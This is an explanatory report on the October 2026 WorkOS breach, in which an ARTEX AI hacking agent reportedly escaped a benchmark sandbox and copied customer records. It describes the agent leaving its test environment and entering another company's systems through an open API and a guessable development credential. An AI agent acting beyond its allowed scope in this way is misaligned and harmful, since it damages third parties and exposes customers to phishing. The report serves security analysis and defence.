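# The WorkOS breach of October 2026 and the ARTEX hacking agent that reportedly escaped its test environment

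## AI penetration-testing tools, test environments and the company WorkOS

In late October 2026 an AI agent built with ARTEX, a tool for testing computer security, entered an internal sales application at the US software company WorkOS and copied customer records. WorkOS traced the access to a security researcher who had since come forward, and an independent forensics firm confirmed the finding. The researcher says that the agent escaped from a test environment during an evaluation, that its contact with WorkOS was unintended, and that they have deleted the data and shared it with nobody. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 6 November, states the researcher's account as fact along with the confirmed finding, while Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) attributes the claim of an escape to the researcher.

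### What WorkOS sells

WorkOS sells software that other companies use to handle sign-in in their own products. For example, if a company makes accounting software for businesses, its larger customers will want their staff to log in with their existing work accounts (single sign-on) and departing employees to lose access on the day they leave. These features are slow to build and easy to get wrong, so the accounting company can buy them from WorkOS instead. WorkOS's products include login and user management, single sign-on, multi-factor authentication, permissions, audit logs, sign-in for AI agents, and a service that keeps user accounts in sync with a customer's staff directory.

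Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, a report for a Russian security site, describes WorkOS as the company that guards the entrance to OpenAI and Anthropic. WorkOS handles sign-in for many companies, so an intruder in its sign-in service might reach a great many organisations at once. But in its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS reported no evidence of access to its production services. The copied records came from sales and customer-support systems.

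Those records are still useful to a fraudster because, as WorkOS warned its customers, contact details and details of earlier conversations can make a fraudulent request look legitimate. A sign-in supplier's customer list is more sensitive than most because it probably includes many people who administer logins at their own companies and can give others access. A message to one of them that mentions a real colleague and a real support conversation has a fair chance of being believed.

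### Penetration testing and AI agents

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The owner and tester normally agree in advance on a scope, which defines the systems the tester may attack, when the tester may attack them, and what is off limits. Within that scope, the tester uses the same techniques as a criminal, then reports the weaknesses so the owner can fix them. The owner's permission distinguishes this work from a criminal attack, and it does not extend to other companies' systems.

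Developers of testing tools usually state this condition in a notice. The one for Strix, an open-source tool broadly similar to ARTEX, reads "Only test apps you own or have permission to test." According to VPNCentral's *Apex launches as an AI pentesting agent that attacks live apps*, the company Pensar attached a similar notice to its tool, Apex. These notices are addressed to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the tool and sets its goal, and do not prevent the program from acting on a system outside the agreed scope.

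Penetration testers have long used automatic scanners, which run through a prepared list of checks and report which ones found something. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, and it chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Suppose a city library wants to know whether its website shows the right opening hours for every branch. A link checker, which works like a scanner, visits each page on a list and reports the ones that fail to load. An agent is given the goal in a sentence. It opens the page for the harbour branch and finds a notice that the branch moved in the spring. The model uses the notice to choose its next step, which no one had listed in advance. It looks for the new address and compares the hours given there.

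ARTEX and similar tools divide penetration testing among several agents. Digital Matters' *What Is ARTEX?* (2026) describes a loop in which one model splits the goal into smaller jobs and gives them to other models, and their findings shape the next set of jobs.

In security testing, the loop can find weaknesses that a fixed list misses. The practitioner newsletter Executive Offense describes how a system from XBOW, which builds AI testers, reasoned about which users should see which records and so found access flaws that traditional scanners overlook. VPNCentral places such agents between scanners and expensive manual tests.

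The drawback of this flexibility is that the operator does not know in advance every step the agent will take. In the library example, the notice about the move might link to the website of the shopping centre that now houses the branch, and an agent told only to find the hours could well follow that link off the library's own site. Keeping an agent within bounds takes a limit on what it can reach as well as a clear goal.

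### Benchmarks and why they run in a test environment

The researcher told WorkOS that the agent had been running cybersecurity benchmark evaluations. These benchmarks are fixed sets of hacking tasks used to measure how capable an agent is. In a typical task, the agent must break into a small computer system through a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is the share of tasks solved. Because every agent gets the same tasks, an evaluator can compare language models or see whether a change to a tool improved it.

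The meaning of a benchmark score depends on the tasks chosen. Pensar published a benchmark called Argus alongside its Apex tool. VPNCentral reports that Argus concentrates on newer web technology and on attacks that combine several weaknesses, whereas older exercises often contained a single bug. Even a good set of tasks covers only targets built to be attacked. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead compared agents with human professionals in a real-world test. A count of solved tasks also does not measure whether an agent keeps to its scope, unless the benchmark's designers score that too.

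Benchmark results are meaningful only if the agent carries out real attacks, so evaluators run benchmarks in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a set of computers meant to be cut off from outside systems. If the agent does something destructive, it damages machines set up for testing. Evaluators can also return every target to its starting state before the next run, which improves the measurement.

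Complete isolation is often impractical, partly because these tools can depend on outside language models. ARTEX has no model of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says it connects to models from outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Unless the operator runs a model on local machines, ARTEX has to exchange messages with a provider's servers, so it would not work in a sandbox with no connection. An IT Brief UK article on another testing tool, Darkmoon, notes that local models offer tighter control over data, but outside frontier models may reason better on complex tasks. An evaluator who wants to measure the strongest models will therefore usually need an outside connection. Some tasks also require the agent to download software or look up documentation.

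The cautious solution is to allow only the connections that the test needs. A mistake in those rules can leave a route to the open internet, and an agent looking for systems to attack may then find real ones. The word "escape" covers any case in which an agent's activity reaches systems outside its test environment, whether the agent defeated a barrier or found none, though these two cases differ greatly in how alarming they are.

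### ARTEX from release to closure

A user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026). The FBI also dates the release to July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. The developer described ARTEX as a tool for authorised security testing within defined scopes. An operator sets a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps to reach it. In September, the tool won a simulated-attack contest held by the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to research by the security company Wiz cited in *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (IntelFusions, 2026).

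According to the FBI, attackers were using ARTEX by August at the latest, within weeks of its publication. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described one such case on 7 October, and Autumn-27 took the code off GitHub the next day.

The developer left a statement in its place. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes from the statement, in which Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks, called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent," and announced that ARTEX would become closed-source (its code would no longer be public) and receive no more updates. Greig adds that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool. CrowdStrike's report of the day before neither supports nor contradicts the denial of association, because it called the South Korean attacker unknown.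 Critics can object to the tool's publication without alleging that the developer took part in the attacks.

In almost all the reported misuse, people had chosen the targets. Digital Matters reviewed the reports available on 4 November and found that every one described an operator choosing ARTEX's targets. WorkOS published the researcher's account two days later. If that account is right, this case differs from the earlier ones because the agent broke into a company its operator had never selected.

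Users had already copied the code widely by the time of the closure. GitHub lets any user make a personal copy of a public project, called a fork, and by 8 October users had made more than 12,000 forks of ARTEX, according to IntelFusions, which cites Wiz. That figure is hard to reconcile with an FBI estimate that the project collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, in its first ten weeks, because popular projects normally have more stars than forks. A rush to copy the code in the last days before its removal might explain some of the gap, but neither source explains it. The fork count is better evidence of wide copying than of how many people used ARTEX.

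Other people have since renamed and translated the tool. Zorz mentions versions called ScopeWeaver and ARTEX PRO. The FBI lists ARTEX PRO as a commercial edition, but *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) counts it among the renamed forks. In late November, several people were still offering the code on GitHub. One of them refused to take it down, and Cox (2026) titled a newsletter after the refusal, *I’m not going to remove the repository*.

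### The dispute over publishing such tools

Arguments about publishing attack tools are much older than AI agents. Zorz compares ARTEX with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which both testers and attackers have used for years. Metasploit is an open-source collection of ready-made attack code that a tester can use to show an owner that a weakness is real. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that imitates a skilled intruder inside a network, and criminals have relied on pirated copies of it. Attackers adopted both tools, even though only Metasploit was open. In Zorz's view, ARTEX has followed the same path faster, in about three months.

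David Shipley of Beauceron Security thinks the comparison fails. He was criticizing CyberStrikeAI, an earlier open-source tool that, according to Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*, uses AI to direct more than 100 attack programs and has links to the attacker who breached hundreds of firewalls. In remarks that longform.social reproduces, Shipley called publicly releasing such tools "irresponsible" and described it as "a whole new ballgame" compared with tools that ethical hackers could use responsibly.

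Someone using Metasploit has to know which piece of attack code suits the target, interpret the result and decide what to try next. An agent does much of this itself. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions and lets small groups run several campaigns at once. If a shortage of skilled labour was holding attackers back, a free agent eases that shortage in a way that a library of attack code could not, and Shipley has the stronger argument on this point.

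But defenders are also short of skilled workers. A small company that can afford one manual test a year could run an agent every week. SANS, a training organisation, offers a course on testing AI systems, *SEC536*, and a paper on how AI turns penetration testing from a check at a single point in time into continuous work. Zorz reports that WorkOS itself began using ARTEX after the breach to look for its own exposed systems.

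None of this requires a tool to be free for anyone to download, since a vendor could sell the same service to customers it has checked. Advocates of publication need to show a further benefit, and they tend to cite inspection. ASC-IT, the company behind Darkmoon, told IT Brief UK that users should be able to audit how a tool handles sensitive information instead of having to trust a closed product. That is a sound reason for a client to prefer open code, but it does not address criminal use of the same download. VPNCentral adds that outsiders can check a developer's claims when both the tool and its benchmark are public. Security firms can also study open code to learn how to recognise attacks made with it.

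Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the publication of such tools depends on what defenders do with them. An attacker needs only one usable weakness and can act on it at once, while a defender has to find as many as possible and then repair them, which takes people and time. However, Digital Matters reports that Wiz found nothing new in the individual techniques ARTEX used, so familiar precautions such as prompt repairs and stronger logins still work against it. An organisation that tests itself and fixes what it finds may benefit overall, but the many organisations that do neither will only face more capable attackers.

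The closure has done little to contain ARTEX since October. Operators control the tool through a web console, and researchers can count the consoles that are visible from the internet. The Hacker News, citing research by the security company Intezer, reports 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the closure. Fewer than ten new consoles a week appeared in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the closure. An English translation went up on GitHub the day the original came down, and it had more than 6,900 forks by 24 November.

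The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server appears twice, and half of all consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. Many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, so the 7,596 new ones represent far fewer new attackers. Consoles hidden from the internet are not counted. The Hacker News fairly describes the growth as the opposite of what the takedown was supposed to achieve, but this does not show that the takedown caused it. The removal came one day after CrowdStrike's report, and the publicity about attacks may have drawn in more users than the closure did. Nobody can say how much growth there would have been if the original had stayed online.

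Closing the source could still affect the tool's future. If Autumn-27 keeps to the statement and publishes no further versions, any improvements will have to come from whoever maintains the copies. Users also lose a source they could trust. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for somebody else to get in. That may deter some criminals, but it probably deters companies that want to test their own systems more, since they have more to lose from running a compromised program inside their networks.

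Attackers who give up ARTEX can use other tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) treats it as one of a family of frameworks. The Hacker News names PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and HexStrike AI as others that work in the same way, although by its count ARTEX is the most widely deployed. The FBI's announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" toward largely automated attacks. Withholding a tool has the most effect before its first release. ARTEX was first released ten weeks before the closure, and the researcher's agent first entered the WorkOS application seventeen days after the closure.

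## What happened at WorkOS between 25 October and 6 November 2026

Almost everything publicly known about how the breach unfolded comes from two bulletins that WorkOS published on 2 and 6 November 2026. They cover twelve days, from the agent's first confirmed access on Sunday 25 October to Friday 6 November, when the company announced where the agent had come from.

### From the first access to the second bulletin

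The application the agent entered was an internal tool that sales and customer-facing staff used to look up and manage customer accounts. It gathered information from several other systems, including WorkOS's customer relationship management system (CRM), which stored the company's contacts and dealings with customers. Employees could then see an account's contacts, history and recent conversations in one place. The agent got in through the tool's API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests.

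WorkOS says the first confirmed unauthorised access to the API was on 25 October. There may have been earlier access that investigators could not confirm. The company's timeline has no entry for the next four days, so it is unclear whether the agent stayed active or came back later.

On Friday 30 October, the agent retrieved records in bulk through a rapid series of requests. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of the connected systems, and WorkOS traced the queries to the tool and closed it to the public the same day. The bulk retrieval had already ended by then, and WorkOS has not explained why the agent stopped when it did.

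Over that day and the next, WorkOS secured the tool's login check and revoked or replaced the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) for the connected services. A tool that draws on other systems normally holds credentials for them, and replacing these makes any stolen copies useless. On 31 October, according to Bot Mutiny, the company blocked internet access to everything it had developed for internal use.

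WorkOS publicly disclosed the breach on Monday 2 November, three days after its discovery, and began notifying customers the same day. By then it had hired an independent forensics firm, but it did not say who the intruder was. WorkOS began its own tests with ARTEX on 3 November, according to Bot Mutiny.

The researcher contacted WorkOS after the first bulletin appeared. Between 3 and 5 November, they accepted responsibility and, at WorkOS's request, supplied details of the agent's requests, their timing and other traces of its activity. WorkOS's security team and the forensics firm compared this material with the company's logs and concluded that the claim was genuine. The researcher also told WorkOS that they had deleted the data. WorkOS published its second bulletin on 6 November, a week after discovering the breach.

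### The records within the agent's reach

WorkOS lists four kinds of exposed information:

- **Business contact details:** names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers.
- **Account and relationship information:** the history of each customer's account and of WorkOS's sales dealings with it.
- **Customer communications:** summaries of and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and conversations with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.
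- **Operational metadata:** how customers use WorkOS's products, and whether their sign-in connections and links to staff directories are working properly.

A limited number of the support discussions also contained email addresses of end users, the people who log in to products made by WorkOS's customers. In the earlier example of an accounting company that buys its sign-in features from WorkOS, an end user might be a bakery's bookkeeper who uses the accounting software and has never heard of WorkOS. The bookkeeper's address could end up in WorkOS's records if the accounting company wrote to ask why the bookkeeper could not log in.

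It is harder to tell what was exposed in support conversations than in a database column of phone numbers, because participants can type anything, and customers sometimes paste in a password or a key. WorkOS lists no passwords or keys among the exposed information, but it would have had to search the text of the conversations to be sure there were none.

WorkOS also has not said how much of each kind of information the agent copied in the bulk retrieval. In its first bulletin, WorkOS wrote that the tool "provided access" to the same four kinds, and that the information actually accessed included contact details and summaries of communications. In the second, it called all four "exposed", which can mean that an intruder took the records or only that it could reach them. It is therefore safest to read the list as what the agent could have copied.

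Three days into its investigation, WorkOS said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its production services or application data, which presumably means the information its products hold for customers. This was only modest assurance so early in the investigation, particularly since the company's monitoring had missed the agent for five days. WorkOS was more definite in its second bulletin, writing that the incident had affected only data in its sales and customer support systems and that the forensics firm had validated this finding. If that is right, the agent never reached the logins that WorkOS handles for other companies.

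### How much the agent copied

WorkOS confirmed a bulk retrieval and a high volume of requests, but it has not said how many records, people or customer companies were involved. The agent may well have taken a large amount of customer data, though WorkOS has not published enough to establish this.

The number of requests a program makes is weak evidence of how much data it copies. Suppose WorkOS's staff normally open 300 accounts a day in total. A usage chart would show the same jump if, in one hour, a program opened 2,000 different accounts or the same 100 accounts twenty times each, but it would have copied twenty times as many accounts in the first case.

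The only large number in the coverage, at least 3,000 companies, is the number of companies that use WorkOS's services, not the number affected by the breach. BleepingComputer, a security news site whose reporting Bot Mutiny relays, took the figure from WorkOS's website. The number of affected companies could be much smaller if the agent copied only part of the records, or larger, since a sales team normally also keeps records on former customers and on companies it hopes to win. Because one company can have several contacts, the copied records could include many times more people than companies.

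The agent retrieved customer records in bulk, but the public does not know how many. WorkOS probably has at least an approximate count. On 2 November, it wrote that it was reviewing the affected records to determine how each organisation was affected and would contact affected customers directly, which it could not do without a list of them. Two days later, Antipov wrote that the exact number of affected organisations was still unknown. WorkOS does not appear to have published a count, or any further bulletin, by early December.

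### What the records mean for customers

Stolen information about who works where and what they discussed last month cannot be changed the way a stolen password can. WorkOS advised its customers to check unexpected requests, even convincing ones, before sharing sensitive information or taking action. Antipov named targeted phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular recipient) as the main risk, and noted that a fraudster could pose as a WorkOS employee or a familiar contact at another company.

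The job titles would help such a fraudster identify the people who can change login settings. The operational metadata might be even more useful, because the fraudster could use it to contact a customer just after its directory connection fails, when the customer expects to hear from WorkOS.

Earlier breaches show that criminals want records of this type. Workday, which makes personnel software, confirmed in August 2025 that attackers had posed as human-resources staff to deceive employees and had then entered an outside supplier's CRM. Workday said the attackers had obtained only contact details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond Workday* argues that such details are "far from harmless", since attackers can use them to make phishing by message or phone more convincing. Security researchers linked the attack to ShinyHunters, an extortion group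 that has targeted CRM records at large companies around the world. The WorkOS tool also held conversations and account histories, so its records would have been more useful to a fraudster than those taken in the Workday breach.

Extortion is the other danger. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a notice from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes a breach that the sales-intelligence company Klue detected on 12 June 2026. The intruder accessed customer data in CRM and other systems connected to Klue's platform, then began an extortion campaign against the affected organisations. WorkOS is also a supplier, and its customers might have faced extortion too if a criminal had found the tool first.

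The WorkOS case differs from both of these because the person responsible came forward and reports having deleted the data. If the researcher did so and shared nothing, the danger from this copy is over. But customers can't check whether data on someone else's computer was deleted, and being cautious takes little effort. Some of the copied details would also stay useful longer than others. A reference to a particular support conversation might be convincing for a few months, while a person's name, employer and role can stay accurate for years.

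No customer appears to have publicly reported misuse of the records by early December 2026. This is mildly reassuring at best, because someone who receives a convincing fraudulent message rarely learns where the sender got the details.

### How the account changed between the bulletins

The two bulletins describe the same intrusion, but someone who read only the first would have come away with a different idea of it.

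| | First bulletin, 2 November | Second bulletin, 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Not identified | A security researcher's AI agent |
| Tool | An "AI-assisted offensive security framework" | ARTEX |
| Explanation | None given; a passage on the rise of attacks by AI agents | Escape from a test environment, without malicious intent |
| First access | Not given; discovery on 30 October | 25 October |
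| End-user email addresses | Not mentioned | In a limited number of support discussions |
| Extent of the breach | Only CRM and support data, on "current analysis" | Only sales and support systems, validated by a forensics firm |
| Fate of the data | Not addressed | Deleted and not shared, according to the researcher |

The first bulletin does not contradict the second. WorkOS's phrase, "offensive security", is the industry's name for penetration testing and related work, so it fits a researcher's tool as well as a criminal's. The company did not call the intruder a criminal, but it wrote that the framework had automated "reconnaissance and exploitation attempts", and it devoted a section of the bulletin to the growing use of AI agents in real intrusions. That section linked to reports by Wiz, Google and CrowdStrike, all of them about ARTEX, which suggests that WorkOS had already recognised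 the tool. Most readers would have concluded that WorkOS was the latest victim of a deliberate attack, and the company may have believed so itself.

WorkOS opened its second bulletin by stating that the activity "wasn't the work of an actor with malicious intent". It also disclosed that the agent had been in the tool for five days before anyone noticed, that the records included some end users' addresses, and that four gaps in WorkOS's own protections had let the agent in. The company acknowledged that the missing controls would have mitigated or prevented the incident.

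In both the original and new explanations, the agent copied the records without permission. An accidental break-in was less worrying for customers mainly because whoever ended up with the data probably had no plan to use it.

### How the press reported each stage

Reporters writing before 6 November treated the breach as the work of hackers, as the first bulletin had suggested. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026), dated 4 November in the trade publication SecurityWeek, grouped WorkOS with the two other companies in its title. Its summary describes hackers who steal access tokens for AI services and use AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. BleepingComputer's first report repeated WorkOS's warning about phishing.

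Antipov also reported on 4 November that hackers had broken into WorkOS. Unlike the first bulletin, Antipov's report said that Michael Grinich, WorkOS's chief executive, had confirmed that the intruder used ARTEX. CrowdStrike had recently reported that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA was using ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, but Antipov cautioned that there was no evidence linking the group to the WorkOS breach. WorkOS supported that caution on 6 November, when it announced that the agent belonged to a researcher.

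The same article's headline was less exact in stating that ARTEX had cracked open WorkOS's CRM. The agent had entered a separate tool that drew on the CRM and other systems. This difference matters for the scale of the breach because the tool also gave access to support discussions and Slack conversations.

BleepingComputer reported the second bulletin the day it appeared, and noted that neither WorkOS nor the researcher had publicly explained how the agent got out. On 8 November, Bot Mutiny listed further gaps in the account, including which language model the agent had used, what safeguards the researcher had in place and whether any customer had reported misuse. Zorz's article for Help Net Security on 9 November quoted WorkOS's description of the escape but was mostly about deliberate attacks by other users of ARTEX.

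The researcher has remained anonymous, and the later articles from Bot Mutiny and Zorz both base the researcher's account on WorkOS's bulletin. The agreement between the articles is therefore not further evidence that the escape happened as described.

SecurityWeek's article still gives the early version, listing WorkOS among the victims of hackers. SecurityWeek last revised it on the day of publication, two days before the second bulletin.

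## The four security gaps that let the agent in

The sales tool ran on what WorkOS calls a legacy platform, an older shared system that hosted programs for the company's own staff. WorkOS had already moved most of those programs to a newer platform with stronger built-in protections, but not this one, and it has not said why.

A shared platform can apply the same protections to every program on it, for example by making staff sign in before any program responds. The developers of a small tool then don't have to build those protections or remember to switch them on. A program left on the old platform has only the protections its own developers gave it.

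Weak protection mattered more for this tool than for most because the tool connected to several other systems. Strict login rules on a CRM do little to stop an intruder who gets in through a tool like this, since the tool uses its own credential to send requests to the CRM. WorkOS identified four gaps in the tool's protections.

### Access from the internet

Only employees need to reach an internal tool, and companies usually limit access with network rules that accept connections only from the company's own network or from devices already verified as an employee's. These rules block a stranger's request before it reaches the tool, so a mistake in the tool's own login does less harm.

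WorkOS's rules were too permissive and left the API open to the whole internet, where, in the company's words, "anyone who found the API could send requests to it." Such a mistake is easy to overlook because the tool still works normally for staff. WorkOS has not said how long the API had been open or how the agent found it. The company closed off that access on 30 October.

### A development credential that worked in production

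An outsider who found the API should still have had to get past its login. Developers often give a program a simple credential while they build it on their own computers. This is safe enough as long as the program holds only made-up data and nobody else can connect to it. The production version, which staff use with real data, should reject that credential and require one that nobody could guess.

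The production version of the sales tool accepted the development credential. WorkOS describes the credential as weak and predictable, and says its controls failed to keep the credential out of production. An intruder might need only a handful of attempts to guess a predictable credential. WorkOS has not published the credential or the number of attempts the agent made.

A company can catch this mistake with an automatic check that scans each new version of a program for development credentials and blocks the release if it finds any. It can also require employees to sign in to internal tools under their own names, with a second proof of identity, so there is no shared credential to guess. The lapse is awkward for WorkOS because it sells software for this purpose, but a badly configured staff tool is poor evidence about the quality of its products.

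According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS blocked this login method on 30 and 31 October. The company was still adding controls to stop development credentials from reaching production when it published its second bulletin. Those controls matter more for the future because developers could make the same mistake in another program.

### No limit on the rate of requests

A rate limit caps the number of requests a user or program can make in a given period. A sensible limit would rarely affect an employee looking up accounts, but a program copying the whole database would hit it almost immediately. The sales tool's API had no rate limit, so after logging in, the agent could send requests as fast as the tool could process them.

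To see how much difference a limit can make, suppose a tool holds 60,000 records, returns one record per request and can answer 50 requests a second.

| Limit on requests | Time needed to copy every record | Records copied within five days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 60,000 |
| 60 a minute | 16 hours 40 minutes | 60,000 |
| 500 a day | 120 days | 2,500 |

The most an intruder can copy is the rate limit multiplied by the time until somebody intervenes, so a loose limit helps only if detection is quick. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, an employee who noticed and stopped the copying after two hours would have protected 88% of the records, whereas an intruder facing no limit would have finished long before then. If nobody had noticed for five days, the intruder would have copied everything even with the limit.

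A limit must also account for how much each request returns. If one request in this example could fetch 100 records, an intruder restricted to 60 requests a minute would have the whole database in ten minutes.

WorkOS promised to fix all four gaps, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Zorz lists a new request limit among the repairs. A limit is less urgent now that outsiders can't reach the tool, but it would still help against an intruder who had taken over an employee's computer.

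### Five days without detection

Monitoring software records activity on a system and alerts someone when it looks unusual. The agent's first confirmed access could have triggered an alert because it came from outside the company, took place on a Sunday, and used a development credential to log in to a production API, which should never work. A simple rule could flag any of these without identifying the visitor as an AI agent.

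No such alert reached WorkOS's staff before an employee noticed the effects of the bulk retrieval on 30 October. WorkOS had logs detailed enough to compare with the researcher's evidence afterwards, so it seems likely that the company was recording at least some of the agent's activity but had nothing in place to flag it.

In its first bulletin, WorkOS wrote that attacks by AI agents increase the need for monitoring that connects suspicious activity across systems. That would have helped here, since an odd login to the sales tool and a surge of CRM queries are more alarming together than separately. Bot Mutiny reports that WorkOS is adding alerts for unusual patterns of access. The company will have to set them carefully, because staff who receive too many false alarms tend to ignore them.

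### Whether the missing controls would have stopped the agent

WorkOS wrote that with these controls in place the incident "would have been mitigated or prevented entirely." That claim is easy to accept because it would be true even if the controls had only reduced the damage. Asking what each control would have done alone is more informative.

Closing the API to the internet would almost certainly have prevented the breach, unless the agent had found another way into WorkOS's network. Rejecting the development credential would probably have prevented it too, but with the API still open, the agent could have kept looking for another flaw in the login.

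A request limit could have reduced the amount copied, or slowed the copying until someone noticed, but it could not have kept the agent out. Better monitoring would also have helped only after the agent had entered. An alert on 25 October would have prevented the bulk retrieval five days later if WorkOS had closed the tool that day, though the agent might already have seen some records.

The agent therefore needed both the open API and the predictable credential to get in the way it did. Companies use several layers of protection so that one mistake is not enough to let an attacker in, but this works much better when the layers fail independently. As another invented example, suppose that 1 internal tool in 50 is open to the internet and 1 in 50 accepts a weak credential. If the two mistakes are unrelated, only 1 tool in 2,500 will have both, but if both come from running on the same neglected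 platform, as many as 1 in 50 could.

The sales tool was closer to the second case, because it lacked the newer platform's safeguards as a group. WorkOS has not said which of the four gaps the move would have closed. The company is still adding controls on development credentials, which suggests the move alone might not have closed that gap.

WorkOS itself identified the four gaps as the causes. It says the outside forensics firm validated the link to the researcher and the extent of the breach, but does not cite the firm when explaining the causes. Still, companies have little reason to invent embarrassing mistakes, and the four gaps fit the known course of events.

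### Repairs to other systems

WorkOS blocked internet access for all its internally developed tools as well as this one. Bot Mutiny reports that WorkOS set the block at its network edge, where the company's network meets the internet. A block there protects even a badly configured tool, so WorkOS did not have to find every similar mistake first.

WorkOS also replaced the connected services' credentials, a sensible precaution whether or not the agent had obtained any. The company is still moving its remaining internal programs to the newer platform. Until it finishes, those programs will depend heavily on the network block.

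On 3 November, WorkOS began running regular ARTEX tests, which approach the company from outside, as the researcher's agent did. These tests could find tools that are open even though the company's records list them as private. An earlier test might well have found the sales tool, since an ARTEX agent did find it.

A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because an agent can take a different route on each run and one run may miss a gap that another would find. Tests from outside also can't examine the programs that WorkOS has now closed to the internet. A weak credential in one of those programs could go unnoticed until an intruder got past the block.

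Using ARTEX carries its own risks. Unless WorkOS downloaded the original code before it was withdrawn, it must have used one of the circulating copies, which may contain backdoors. If WorkOS uses an outside language model, details of its security weaknesses may also pass through the provider's servers. WorkOS can manage both risks by inspecting the code and choosing the model carefully. It also needs to keep its own agent away from other companies' systems.

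### How much the breach depended on AI

A human attacker could have used the same gaps. Open APIs and guessable credentials are old mistakes, and ordinary scanners can look for both. Once inside, an intruder could have copied the records quickly with a short, conventional script.

WorkOS gave AI a larger role in its first bulletin, writing that AI agents increase the speed and scale of attacks on exposed applications. The general claim is reasonable, but the company's evidence for it came from other attacks.

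Some of those other attacks were fast. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) relays an FBI warning that criminals using ARTEX had gained privileged access (more control than an ordinary user has) in less than three hours. Zorz cites a case from Microsoft in which an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes.

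Nobody has published comparable timings for the WorkOS breach, including when the agent first contacted the company's systems, so the public can't tell how quickly it got in. The five days between the first confirmed access and the bulk retrieval are slow by comparison, and a person could easily have moved faster.

There is equally little evidence on whether the agent's persistence mattered. An agent can keep trying different approaches all night without anyone at the keyboard, which would have helped a lot if the login took thousands of attempts, but hardly at all if the agent guessed the credential on its second try. Without knowing which language model the agent used, nobody outside the investigation can judge whether the break-in required an especially capable one.

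The agent may have been better than a scanner at working out how to use the API. A company's internal tools have no public manual, so a scanner might only report that the API was open and leave a person to work out what it contained. WorkOS has not said how much of this work the agent had to do.

AI may have mattered most because it could attack WorkOS without anyone deciding to. A human tester would probably have recognised another company's customer records and stopped, but the agent copied them in bulk. If the researcher's account is accurate, the breach would probably not have happened without an agent free to choose its own steps, even though the break-in may have required little skill. If somebody instead directed the agent at WorkOS, AI may have done little more than save that person some work.

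## How well the escape account is supported

WorkOS made five claims in the explanation it published on 6 November. It attributed none of them to another source, but it had the means to check only the first.

| Claim | Who vouches for it | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's agent made the requests | The researcher, WorkOS and the forensics firm | Request details, timestamps and leftover files, compared with WorkOS's logs |
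| The agent was running a benchmark | The researcher | The benchmark's tasks, and the scores and records from that run |
| The agent left an isolated environment | The researcher | The environment's network rules on 25 October and its record of outgoing connections |
| The contact with WorkOS was unintended | The researcher | The agent's goal and target list, and any later instructions |
| The researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody | The researcher | A search of the researcher's computers, backups and online accounts |

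None of the evidence in the last column is public. Even for the first claim, WorkOS has published only the result of the comparison and has not named the forensics firm.

### Matching the researcher's files with WorkOS's logs

WorkOS knew something about the tool before the researcher made contact. Antipov reports that by 4 November the company's chief executive had cited two labels in the web requests as signs of ARTEX. Programs normally attach a short label to identify themselves, and one of the two contained the tool's name. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, summarises an FBI notice that lists the same sign, along with rapid bursts of traffic and automated API queries.

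The labels are good evidence that the intruder used ARTEX, because WorkOS found them without the researcher's help. They do little to identify the intruder, though, because many users had already copied the code and anyone running a copy can send requests with the same label.

Investigators needed records from the operator's end to connect the activity to one person. A server's log typically shows the time of each request, the sender's internet address, what the sender asked for and whether the server supplied it. The operator's computer may hold the agent's list of requests and any replies it saved.

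WorkOS has not described its comparison in detail, but an invented example shows how one can work. Suppose a company's log shows that a visitor opened a furniture maker's account at 14:03:07 and a dental clinic's at 14:03:09, then asked for an account that did not exist. Someone who accepts responsibility hands over a file with the same three requests in the same order, but each time is four seconds earlier. A constant four-second difference is no cause for concern, since two computers' clocks rarely agree exactly. If the file also includes a saved reply with the old wording of a support note that an employee rewrote at 15:00, that copy must come from before then.

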